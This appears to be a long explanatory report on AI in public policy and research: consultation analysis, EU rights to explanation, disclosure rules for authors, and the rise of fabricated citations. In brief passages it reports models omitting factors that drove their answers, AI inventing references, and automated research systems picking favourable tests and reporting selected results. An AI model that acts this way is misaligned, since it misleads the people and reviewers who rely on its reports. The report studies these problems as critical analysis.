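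Privacy is the most serious obstacle. People who write about disability benefits often describe their illnesses, and removing names may not be enough to hide who they are. Publishing only the responses of those who agree would protect the others, but the published set might then differ from the full one. The decision to publish can also lie outside the government. Parallel Parliament's *Independent Water Commission* carries a minister's reply that the commission should decide whether to publish the submissions it received.

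A department could avoid much of this by showing each respondent only their own record. The woman who wrote about sugar would enter a reference number, see that her response had been assigned the theme "freedom of choice", and report that labelling was missing. These reports could not replace a blind check, because campaigners might flood a department with objections and people who complain are not a random sample. But they might expose a misunderstood theme early, and they would let respondents check how their own answers were recorded, which none of the standards does.

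Tracing also has limits that better links wouldn't remove. A reader who follows the links from a theme sees only the responses Consult put there. To find the ones it left out, she would need the whole set, including responses with no theme. People can also reasonably disagree about where a response belongs, so an "error" is sometimes only a difference of opinion between Consult and a reviewer. Even a perfect count of what respondents said wouldn't show how much it should influence a policy. Respondents choose to take part, and a charity that speaks for thousands of patients may count as one response. The Water Commission's staff also reviewed stakeholders' responses by hand, which probably did more for their arguments than a more accurate count would have.

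DSIT also notes that the law is unsettled on how AI fits with the need for officials to read and consider all responses properly. English courts require a public body to take the results of a consultation conscientiously into account. Error rates would help a department show a court that it had captured the common themes, but would be less help in showing that someone had considered a detailed argument that appeared only once.

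### American tools for sorting comments

A single argument matters even more in the United States, where the Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to respond to significant comments on a proposed regulation. A comment can be significant because it contains a new study or identifies a legal flaw, even if nobody else raises the point.

American agencies have long used software to group identical and nearly identical comments, because campaigns can generate huge numbers of them. The Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its 2017 proposal to repeal its net neutrality rules, and New York's attorney general later found that about 18 million were fake. Grouping duplicates is much easier to explain than assigning themes, because anyone can compare two texts and see that they match. The federal Chief Data Officers Council has also piloted tools that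 group comments by topic, and language models can now summarise comments. Both tasks involve the same kind of judgement as Consult's.

American agencies list many of their AI tools in public inventories, which describe systems, as the British register does. But they also publish most comments on Regulations.gov, so outsiders can often compare an agency's summary with the originals. British departments could learn from that. Because American agencies have a duty to respond to comments, the most important ones to check are those a tool hasn't assigned to a theme. If an agency's tool used "Other" as rarely as Consult did in Scotland, someone would need to read every comment it had marked as giving no reason.

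## The right to an explanation in European law

European law lets people demand explanations of some decisions about them. One right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. The AI Act of 2024 adds a second, weaker right. Neither right covers a policy that treats everyone alike, even if officials based it on a report that a language model drafted.

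Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents, but safeguards must be in place. In the contract and consent cases, the person can at least give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 lets people see the personal data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

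Lawyers argued for years about whether that phrase amounts to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, decided in February 2025 that it does.

### A refused phone contract

The CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically and found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. Its system calculated a score from facts such as a person's date of birth and address, without using a generative model.

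The score can still fall under Article 22 even though the operator made the final decision. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the CJEU held that a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it.

CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its logic. The firm went to court, claiming that anything more than it had already told her was a trade secret. It had given her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this insufficient in 2019. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided that the firm had done enough even though it had provided nothing more, and CK sued again.

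Telling someone that factors had "equal weighting" explains little about a decision. Suppose a firm rates a customer's age, address and length of residence from 0 to 100 and rejects anyone whose average is below 55. A customer with ratings of 80, 20 and 50 averages 50 and is rejected. The firm can truthfully tell her that the three factors had equal weight, but she still won't know that she was rejected because of her address. It would be more useful to tell her that an address rating of 35 would have been enough.

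CK also had reason to doubt that the explanation was true. The information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had found that she couldn't afford €10 a month.

The second Austrian court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed at least the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the firm would also have to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

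### What the court required

The CJEU held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. It reasoned that the right is meant to let people contest an automated decision or comment on it, which they can't do effectively if they don't understand the reasons for it.

The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step is enough. But a firm can't refuse to explain its system just because the system is complicated. For a credit profile, the CJEU suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The sentence about the address rated 35 does this. The judges left the Austrian court to decide whether such an explanation would be enough for CK.

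The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list or hold that CK must receive enough information to verify the explanation herself. A different part of Article 15 lets her check that her personal data are correct. However, a clear account of a calculation other than the one that led to the refusal would not meet the test. If the Austrian court confirmed that the result Dun & Bradstreet had shown CK differed from the one that led to the refusal, the company had to explain why.

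The CJEU ruled that a firm claiming an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR because a country can't decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

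This partly substitutes for CK verifying the explanation herself, since someone independent can compare it with the real formula if the authority has staff who can do that. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), also notes that the CJEU only interprets the law, so CK's dispute went back to Vienna for a decision.

### Whether a language model's own explanation could pass

No ruling settles whether a language model's account of its reasons can meet this test, so any answer is legal analysis. Suppose a lender gives a language model a customer's file and tells it to approve or refuse a loan. The model outputs "Refuse", followed by "Your income is too irregular", and the lender sends both to the customer.

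In its favour, this explanation is short and clear, and it identifies the data that supposedly mattered. A loan officer would probably give a reason in much the same form. The CJEU does not require an account of every step, so the lender needn't describe what happened inside the model.

The phrase "actually applied" is difficult to satisfy because it requires something close to what researchers call faithfulness. In experiments, models have omitted factors that changed their answers, so the explanation alone is poor evidence of what led to the refusal. If the customer's postcode led to it, the lender has described a principle the model did not apply. That seems worse than telling CK about equal weighting, which might at least have been true of some calculation.

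The lender could reply that the relevant principles are the ones in its prompt, such as refusing applicants whose debts exceed 40% of their income. This is reasonable, because the prompt is part of the procedure and an applicant could understand it. But the lender would need evidence that the model follows the prompt, since a model told to ignore postcodes may still use them.

A more promising approach is to rerun the application with one detail changed, as in the hint experiments. If the model usually refuses the original but usually approves a version with a steady income, the lender can honestly tell the customer that a steady income would probably have changed the result. If it still usually refuses, the model's explanation is wrong or badly incomplete. The explanation suggests what to test, but the evidence comes from the reruns.

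That test could still miss the postcode, so the lender should also vary any details it cannot lawfully rely on. The explanation would be incomplete, but the CJEU's suggestion about varying the data implies that an incomplete one can be enough.

A lender that can't establish even this much would probably have to change its system, because the CJEU doesn't accept complexity as an excuse. The lender could use the model only to extract income and debts from the documents, and let a fixed rule make the decision. The customer could then check the figures and understand the rule. Trade secrecy would be a smaller problem here than it was for CK, because even a judge who had all of the model's internal numbers wouldn't know from them why the loan was refused.

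### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act distinguishes between *providers*, who develop AI systems or put their names on them, and *deployers*, who use such systems in their work. A ministry that licenses a drafting tool is normally a deployer. Three of the Act's articles deal with explanations, each for a different audience.

According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the article applies when a deployer bases a decision affecting a person on the output of a "high-risk" system listed in Annex III of the Act, such as one that assesses job applicants, creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

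Unlike the GDPR right, the Article 86 right doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it covers an official who reads a system's recommendation and then decides. But it requires less explanation of the system itself. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure, which is a matter of provenance, and the main elements of the decision, which is closer to a justification. Article 86 doesn't expressly require the deployer to explain what made the system produce its output, although the CJEU might interpret "meaningful" as it did in CK's case. The right also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, has published an argument that the right may have limited practical effect for that reason and because it covers only high-risk systems.

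Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output, and to give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limits. Where applicable, the instructions also describe features that help explain an output. A benefit claimant can't demand the instructions under this article, but she has an interest in them because the benefits office needs that information to explain the system to her.

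Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires deployers to tell readers when AI has generated or altered text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Deployers are exempt if either a person has reviewed the text or an editor has had control over it, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Readers of an official report will therefore usually get either a simple notice that AI was used or the name of a body responsible for the text, but not necessarily both.

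The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, set a fairly strict standard for the exception:

- A reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance, which includes checking the facts. Correcting the grammar or having another AI system review the text is not enough.
- If AI makes a substantive change after an editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies.
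- The publisher should make the name and contact details of whoever is responsible easy to find.

European law did not apply to Deloitte's report to the Australian government, but the report is a good test of these guidelines. Deloitte's team used AI at the end of its review to shorten a court summary and complete citations. A new quotation from a judge is plainly substantive, though a publisher might argue that completing citations is only formatting. If an editor had signed off before these changes, the exception would no longer have applied.

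It is less clear who would have had to add the label. The Commission's guidelines exclude a consultant's advice to a client on complying with regulations. A company that commissions an advertisement is also not a deployer if it has no control over the agency's use of AI. A ministry that publishes a consultant's report could therefore argue that it never used AI, and the consultant could argue that it wrote for a client, not the public. The consultant's argument would be weak if the contract provided for publication from the start.

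### Dates and the labelling code

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation delayed many of the rules for high-risk systems, but not the duty to label text.

| Provision | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Article 50(4), labels on public-interest text | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2), machine-readable marks that providers must add to AI output | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
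| Article 86, explanations of individual decisions | Apparently 2 August 2026 |
| Article 13, information for deployers | 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

It is uncertain when Article 86 takes effect in practice, because the Omnibus kept its start date but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply in December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the deployer's argument is right, a benefits office with an older system might owe no explanation under Article 86 for several years. A claimant could reply that the right covers systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already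 exists. The CJEU has not yet had to decide which reading is correct.

A voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts and published on 10 June 2026, explains how to comply with the marking and labelling duties. According to the law firm Morais Leitão, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, assessed it as adequate on 8 and 9 July. Signatories can therefore use it to demonstrate compliance, but those who don't sign must still comply with the law. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary code of practice* describes three free icons for marking deepfakes, content generated entirely by AI and content that AI has partly altered.

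About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The European Commission has since listed 266, of which 219 signed the section for deployers. They include the European Court of Auditors, the National Bank of Romania and two regional councils, but no national ministry. Ministries may expect to rely on human review instead. Enforcement may be uneven at first because several countries had still not appointed the authorities that supervise AI systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

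### A benefit cut for everyone

Suppose a ministry wants to save money on housing allowance. Officials give a language model 300 studies, and it drafts a report concluding that a cut of €30 a month would not lead to more evictions. The model leaves out one large study, which found that evictions rose after a similar cut. A senior official checks the figures in the draft and approves it, and the ministry publishes the report under its own name. Parliament then cuts everyone's allowance by €30.

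A tenant who can no longer pay her rent wants to know how the ministry reached its conclusion. Her neighbour has also lost €30 a month, but because an automated system wrongly classified him as living with a partner.

| Provision | Who gets what explanation | The neighbour | The tenant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A person subject to a significant, fully automated decision can ask the organisation for the procedure and principles actually applied. | Can demand this. | Cannot. No automated system made a decision about her. |
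| AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system can ask the deployer about the system's role and the main elements of the decision. | Could demand this if an official had made the final decision. | Cannot. Parliament made the cut, and a drafting tool is not on the list. |
| AI Act, Article 13 | A deployer is entitled to information about a high-risk system from its provider. | Gets nothing directly, though his benefits office gets instructions. | Gets nothing, and nor does the ministry, since the tool is not high-risk. |
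| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Readers must get a label on AI-generated text about matters of public interest, unless the exception applies. | Not relevant, because a private letter is not a publication. | Probably gets no label, because an official reviewed the report. She can find out who is responsible for it. |

If the ministry had given the model the tenant's own file, she could ask to see her data and learn why the ministry had used it, but that still wouldn't entitle her to an explanation of the report.

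The official is also unlikely to have caught the problem in review. Every figure in the report may be correct, and checking the facts in a draft doesn't reveal a missing study. An "AI-generated" label wouldn't reveal the omission either, though it might prompt someone to look.

### Whether to extend the right to general policy

The CJEU's reason for recognising CK's right also applies to the tenant. She can't write a useful letter to her member of parliament, and a housing charity can't properly challenge the report, unless they know what it is based on. The mistake also affects many more people than the neighbour's does. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who can't see the reasons for a decision can't challenge one that is unfair or wrong. BEUC is concerned with decisions about individuals, but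 its argument doesn't depend on how many people are affected. A duty to give reasons for general measures is workable, since American agencies already have one.

But the explanation that suits CK would be useless to the tenant. A firm can tell CK which change in her data would have led to a different result, whereas nothing about the tenant would have altered a cut that applies to everyone. The missing study might have altered it. Extending Article 15 or 86 to the tenant unchanged would therefore give her a right to the wrong information, because she needs the evidence for the ministry's conclusion and a record of how the ministry selected that evidence.

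Governments could also object that the report may not have caused the cut. Ministers might have wanted the €30 cut anyway, and parliament might have voted for it without reading the report. An account of how the model chose studies would then explain the report but not the policy, for which ministers already answer to parliament, the press and voters. This is a good reason not to treat the model as the decision-maker, but it does little to justify keeping the evidence private, because parliament, the press and voters also need it to hold ministers to account.

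Giving each person a right to an explanation would also be wasteful. If 300,000 tenants asked for one, the ministry would have to send the same answer 300,000 times, when it could publish it once. The EU would also struggle legally to impose such a duty on national governments, because the GDPR protects personal data, which a general study may not contain, and benefits are largely a national matter.

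The most serious objection is that the right would single out AI. If an official wrote the report and overlooked the same study, the tenant would be harmed just as much, and she would have no right to an explanation of that either. This suggests that the main duty should cover the evidence behind any published study, whether a person or a model wrote it. There is still a case for an additional record when a model selects the evidence, because a ministry can then publish a summary of 300 studies that nobody has opened, whereas an official writing the summary would have had to open them.

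A duty to publish would therefore probably work better than a personal right. The ministry would list all 300 studies, mark the ones the report relied on, publish the model's instructions and name the official who checked the selection. An audit office or ombudsman could inspect anything confidential, much as a court can inspect a trade secret under the CJEU's ruling. Even if the tenant never read the list, a housing charity that knew the field could notice that the report had left out the study on evictions.

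## Disclosure rules for authors of research and evidence reviews

Researchers already have to publish some of the information that the housing ministry could withhold. Most large publishers and scholarly societies require authors to disclose their use of generative AI. Organisations that oversee systematic reviews, which aim to find and assess every relevant study on a question, also expect authors to show that the tool was good enough for the task.

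### What the main rules require

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes recommendations that many medical journals follow, and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises publishers in all fields. The Nature journals have their own policy. SIGCOMM, a leading conference on computer networks, uses the policy of its parent society, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Four organizations that oversee reviews on health, social policy and the environment issued a joint position in 2025: Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence.

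| Rule | Uses that authors must disclose | Where | In what detail | Must they justify the tool? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICMJE | Any use in producing the work | Cover letter and paper | How they used it | No |
| COPE | Writing, making images, collecting or analysing data | Methods or a similar section | Which tool, and how they used it | No |
| Nature | Use of a language model, except to polish the authors' own text | Methods, or another suitable section | Proper documentation, with no list of details | No |
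| ACM, for SIGCOMM | Any use to create content, including code, data and citations | In the paper, for example in the acknowledgements | "Fully", with no list of details | No |
| Cochrane, Campbell, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence | Any use that makes or suggests judgements, such as which studies to include | The section the journal specifies, and the review's protocol | Tool, version, dates, purpose, validation, limitations and any interest the authors have in the tool | Yes |

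ICMJE (2026) added a separate section on AI when it updated its recommendations in January. According to the blog JournalMetrics, where authors disclose AI use in a paper depends on what they used it for. Under ICMJE's earlier guidance, authors were to disclose help with writing in the acknowledgements and help with analysis or figures in the methods.

Authors can comply with most of these rules and still tell readers very little. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) calls a statement such as "AI was used in the preparation of this manuscript" often true but weak, because it could mean that AI checked the grammar or produced the whole argument. Individual journals can ask for more. *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a panel of journal editors held in August, where an editor at the medical journal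 *JAMA* said its authors must give the tool, version, developer, date, purpose and affected content. *JAMA* also bans using AI to draft opinion articles and discourages using it for references.

The joint position on evidence reviews is the only one of the five that requires authors to justify their use of AI. Flemyng and colleagues (2025) base it on RAISE, a set of recommendations on the responsible use of AI in evidence synthesis. Authors have to show that the tool is methodologically sound and suits their review. They can cite published evaluations, point to a similar review that justifiably used the tool, or test it on their own material. They should also describe the planned use in the protocol, written before the review begins, and publish prompts and outputs where practical. They generally don't have to report AI help with spelling, grammar or structure.

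The Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC, 2026) published guidelines on 22 July that require staff to verify every citation and fact in AI-generated content they use in public work. Staff don't have to disclose the use of AI to readers if the content then goes through normal human review. They must disclose it only when independent verification is difficult or impossible, such as when a model has collected a large amount of information from the web. The publication must then also explain how they minimized errors.

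The ACM's policy would have required Deloitte's team to disclose that it used ChatGPT or a similar tool to complete its citations. Under PPIC's guidelines, the team might have disclosed nothing, but it would have had to look up every reference, which would have exposed the invented books.

### What computer scientists disclose

*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, August 2026) found disclosure guidelines at 35 of 65 top computer-science conferences. Most of these guidelines are closely based on a scholarly society's policy. The four main societies have changed their policies only slightly since early 2023, and none specifies which details a disclosure must contain.

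The researchers then asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary it was to disclose AI use for 21 research tasks, from 1 (no need) to 5 (always necessary). They also examined 13,867 disclosure statements from papers submitted to ICLR 2026 or accepted at EMNLP 2025, two AI conferences.

| Task | Average rating | Share of ICLR statements that mention it | Share of EMNLP statements that mention it |
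| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Creating or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Editing a paper to make it easier to read | Below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

Authors therefore mostly disclose the uses that respondents cared about least. Far more authors probably use AI to polish text than to generate data, so this pattern doesn't show that they conceal other uses. To measure concealment, the researchers would have to know how each author had used AI.

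The missing details are better evidence of a problem, since any author could have included them. Of the respondents, 71% wanted authors to state that they took responsibility for the work, but only 23% of ICLR statements and 2% of EMNLP statements did so. In 95 ICLR submissions, the authors stated in identical words that they had used a language model only to polish the text, that the ideas were theirs and that they took full responsibility. This could be true of all 95 papers, though nobody wrote the statement for a particular paper.

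Respondents also thought disclosure mattered more when the AI did most of the work and the author checked its output loosely. Ratings rose by about half a point in that case, and fell by almost as much when the author contributed most and checked the output closely. A rule based only on tasks would not account for this difference.

Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest making disclosure mandatory for tasks rated 3.5 or higher, recommended for those from 2.5 up to 3.5 and optional for the rest. They offer a template in which authors list the mandatory tasks they did and did not use AI for, describe their checks and accept responsibility. The template omits the model's name because fewer than half of the respondents wanted it included, but readers would need the name to repeat an analysis. The respondents volunteered for the survey, so they may hold stronger views on disclosure than other researchers.

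Disclosure seems to be much rarer outside these conferences, where about 64% of the ICLR submissions and 40% of the EMNLP papers had a statement. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) cites a study by He and Bu in which about 70% of journals had policies on AI, but only about 0.1% of the articles examined since 2023 disclosed any use of AI. The rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025.

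### How common fabricated citations have become

Respondents said authors rarely need to disclose that they used AI to format references, but AI can introduce false references this way, as may have happened in Deloitte's report.

ABP Live's *South Africa Pulled Its AI Policy*, a news report, attributes to a study in *Nature* the finding that over 2.5% of academic papers published in 2025 contained a potentially hallucinated citation, up from 0.3% in 2024. The figures actually come from Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, and they cover only three conferences on language technology: ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. The researchers worked in four steps:

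1. They extracted 741,656 references from all 17,842 papers that the conferences and their workshops published in 2024 and 2025.
2. They selected references that seemed to point to arXiv, a large collection of preprints, or to the archive of papers from these and related conferences.
3. They compared each title with those in several databases and flagged it if no match was at least 90% similar. This left 4,104 references in 2,950 papers.
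4. They checked the flagged references by hand and moved on to the next paper once they had found one fabricated citation. They counted a citation as fabricated if they could find no such work, or if at least two key details, such as the title and the journal, matched no reliable source.

They found fabricated citations in 20 of 7,236 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 of 10,606 from 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP 2025, the last of the conferences, the share was 3.7%.

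These are minimum figures, since step 2 left out references to most journals and books. But step 4 also counts some real works as fabricated when their citations get the details badly wrong. By that test, the health department's citation of Manhart's article on sexual partners would count as fabricated, although the article exists in another journal under a slightly different title.

The checks by hand were essential because only 295 of the 2,950 flagged papers contained a fabricated citation. A publisher that rejected every flagged paper would have been wrong nine times out of ten. Most of the false alarms were in papers with a single flagged reference. About three-quarters of the papers with four or more flagged references contained a fabricated citation.

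Sakai and colleagues also caution against attributing every false reference to the author's use of AI. An author may have copied one from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using a model. According to Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, 41.5% of the 97 researchers in another survey copied ready-made references without checking them.

Estimates for other fields are lower. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports an analysis by *Nature*'s news team and a company that sells citation checks. They screened about 4,000 publications from five large publishers, checked the 100 most suspicious by hand, and found at least one invalid reference in 65 of them, or about 1.6% of all the publications screened. If that rate held for the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would be affected. ABP Live attributed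 this number to the 2.5% rate, which would give 175,000.

In biomedicine, an audit published in *The Lancet* found fabricated references in one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 458 in 2025. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports a rate of one in 277 for the first seven weeks of 2026. The audit could verify only 97.1 million of about 125.6 million references, and critics wanted more detail about the AI that helped classify the references. Comparing fields is risky because the studies used different methods, but each study that tracked the rate over time found a steep rise.

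Peer review misses many fabricated references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained.

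Review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabrication than other papers in the *Lancet* audit. This is especially worrying for policy because officials often read a review instead of the studies it covers. Two former medical editors want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. The audit's lead author, Maxim Topaz, would correct a paper with one or two incidental false references but retract it if they are central to its conclusions. Naddaf and Quill report that the ethicists David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini draw a similar distinction, arguing that references in a review can serve as its data, so inventing them amounts to fabricating data.

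### A worked example: screening 5,000 abstracts

Readers can look up a cited study to check whether it was fabricated, but the finished review contains no trace of a real study that a model wrongly left out.

Suppose researchers are reviewing whether cuts to housing allowance lead to more evictions. A database search gives them 5,000 abstracts, and they have a language model decide which ones are relevant. They might report only this:

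> AI was used to assist screening.

The sentence would be true if the model had merely sorted the abstracts and two people had read every one. It would also be true if the model had rejected 4,400 that nobody ever looked at. Now suppose the authors write this instead:

> We screened the 5,000 abstracts with Model X, version 2.1, on 2 March, using the prompt in the appendix. The model kept 600 and excluded 4,400. Two reviewers then read a random sample of 1,000 from the full set, without seeing the model's decisions, and judged 40 abstracts relevant. The model had kept 120 of the 1,000, including 38 of the relevant ones. The two relevant abstracts it had excluded were from studies that reported evictions only as a secondary outcome. We did not change the prompt after drawing the sample. The reviewers also read the other 480 abstracts that the model had kept, and found 190 relevant ones among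 the 600. We added the two that the model had missed. Nobody read the other 3,520 excluded abstracts.

A reader can first work out how often the model missed a relevant abstract. It missed 2 of 40, or 5%. She can then estimate how many relevant abstracts are still missing. The sample contained 880 abstracts that the model had excluded, and two of these were relevant, so

relevant abstracts still missing ≈ 3,520 × 2 / 880 = 8

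The review found 192 relevant abstracts, 190 through the model and two through the sample. If it missed another eight, it found 96% of about 200. The sample gives the same total, since 40 relevant abstracts in 1,000 would mean 200 in 5,000.

Two misses are very few to base an estimate on. A standard 95% confidence interval for the share the model missed runs from about 0.6% to 17%, so the number still missing could plausibly be anywhere from one to 29. Flemyng and colleagues cite an estimated 13% risk that one person screening alone will exclude a relevant study. The model's 5% is lower, but 13% is within the interval, so the authors couldn't yet claim that the model beats a single human screener. Four misses in a sample twice as large, of 80, would give an upper limit of about 12%, which would just support the claim.

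Reporting the numbers also keeps readers from being misled by an overall accuracy figure. The model agreed with the reviewers on 916 of the 1,000 abstracts, which the authors could have reported as "92% accuracy". But only 40 abstracts were relevant, so a tool that rejected every abstract would have scored 96%.

A reader could see from the prompt whether the authors had told the model to exclude, say, studies in other languages. She needs the model's version, not just the word "AI", to look for evaluations of the same tool. The description of the two missed abstracts suggests that the model overlooks studies in which evictions are a side issue. Two cases are weak evidence, but the authors could quickly check by searching the 3,520 unread abstracts for "evict".

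None of these calculations shows whether the missing studies would change the conclusion. Eight small studies might make no difference, while one large study that found a rise in evictions could reverse it. To find out, someone has to read more of the excluded abstracts, and the statement shows the reader how many there are and where to look.

General documentation of Model X could not replace this statement, since the model's developer doesn't know how it performs on abstracts about evictions. For the sample, each reviewer had to read 880 abstracts that the model had excluded, which takes about seven hours at half a minute each. But that time is spent testing the model, which the authors should do anyway, and publishing the results takes only a paragraph.

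### Whether authors can defend each claim

Even the longer statement leaves open whether the authors understand their own review. They might publish all these numbers and still be unable to explain why they gave one study more weight than another, because a model had suggested it. Mirończuk argues that disclosure can't settle this, however detailed it is. His article, from October 2026, reasons as follows:

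1. Journals require authors to take responsibility for their claims, including those that AI helped to produce.
2. A person takes responsibility in more than name only if she has access to the reasons a claim depends on.
3. She therefore needs what he calls authorial warrant, which is the ability to understand, justify and defend the claim without treating the model's output as sufficient justification.
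4. A record of where and how she used a model does not show that she has this ability.

An author needs good grounds only for the claims in her own part of the work. She doesn't need to be able to redo the model's task herself, but she does need to check its output in a way that suits the task, for example by testing code or reading a cited source.

Mirończuk also distinguishes routine delegation from cognitive delegation, in which a model's output becomes a basis for deciding what a paper claims or how it supports the claim. The same tool can be used for either. Delegation is routine when an author uses a model to collect possible references, then assesses each one and searches for others herself. It becomes cognitive if she treats the model's list as the relevant literature, because the list then determines which evidence the paper considers.

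He wants universities to teach researchers to ask themselves which decisions a model shaped and whether they can defend those decisions. Supervisors and reviewers can then test them with questions. He does not want journals to add another form. He acknowledges that nobody has tested whether these proposals work. An author who would lie about using AI could also lie about following good practice.

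His main point seems right, and a case in Naddaf and Quill illustrates it. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, found that a paper in a dental journal had cited his work with the wrong journal name and an identifier that did not lead to it. One of the paper's co-authors told *Nature* that ChatGPT had helped identify references and that the team had independently reviewed and verified all of them. He said the corrupted reference had slipped in during drafting and did not affect the conclusions. A general assurance that people checked everything is therefore weak evidence that any one reference is correct.

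The distinction between routine and other delegated tasks is less reliable. Mirończuk treats formatting as routine because it doesn't ordinarily affect an author's judgement. Deloitte's team also regarded completing citations as formatting, and it cited books that don't exist. The requirement is more reliable if it applies to the claim, whatever the task was called. For example, an author who cites Crawford in support of a point would have to have read the work cited.

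Warrant is also less useful to readers than to authors. A minister's adviser can't question the people who wrote a published review, so she can't tell whether they could defend it. But she can use the numbers in the screening statement without trusting anyone's understanding, if the numbers were reported honestly.

In the screening example, the two demands are largely the same. To defend the claim that their review covers nearly all the relevant research, the authors need a rough estimate of how many studies the model missed, which they get from the same sample that lets a reader calculate the figure. An author who can't fill in the longer statement probably can't defend the claim either. For a judgement such as how much weight to give a study, there may be no comparable number, so the authors have to explain their reasons.

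### The costs of disclosure and the case for judging the work

Authors have reasons to disclose as little as possible. Mirończuk describes an experiment in which 402 American adults judged a researcher who had delegated part of a project. They trusted the researcher less, and expected less accurate work, if the task had gone to a language model rather than a doctoral student. The participants were not researchers and were told nothing about checks on the work, so the experiment mainly shows how people react to a disclosure without such details. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a study in which disclosure ended speculation about who had written an abstract and increased trust. They also point out that an author who discloses help with translation may reveal to reviewers that English is not her first language. They suggest hiding such disclosures until peer review is over.

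A detailed record can also be impossible to produce afterwards. At the editors' panel, an audience member said they had consulted many models in about 100 interactions and could no longer reconstruct them. One editor advised reporting that general pattern honestly. The *JAMA* editor thought that versions, prompts and dates were essential for evaluating and reproducing the work. The panel's moderator, Mark Glickman, noted that choosing an output after trying several models can affect the statistical conclusions. If the housing review had tried ten prompts on the same 1,000 abstracts and reported the best one, its 5% miss rate would probably understate the true rate. The review would need to report the number of attempts but could leave out the full transcripts.

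Minge Xie, one of the editors on the panel, argued that journals can neither prevent AI use nor reliably police it, and should judge the work on its merits. He still expected authors to be transparent and to take responsibility for the intellectual work. There are good reasons for this view. Disclosing how a bad paper was written doesn't improve it. Xie described a submission with a disclosed, AI-generated simulation that looked complete but lacked depth. A rule that relies on honesty also puts honest authors at a disadvantage if readers think less of papers with disclosed AI use.

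How well reviewers can judge research on its merits depends on whether those merits are visible in the finished paper. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) cites an evaluation of two systems that automate research. The systems made errors, such as choosing favourable tests and reporting selected results, that reviewers could easily overlook if they had only the final paper. The evaluators needed the logs and code to detect these errors. Mo acknowledges that keeping such records takes storage and time, and raises privacy problems when the data are sensitive.

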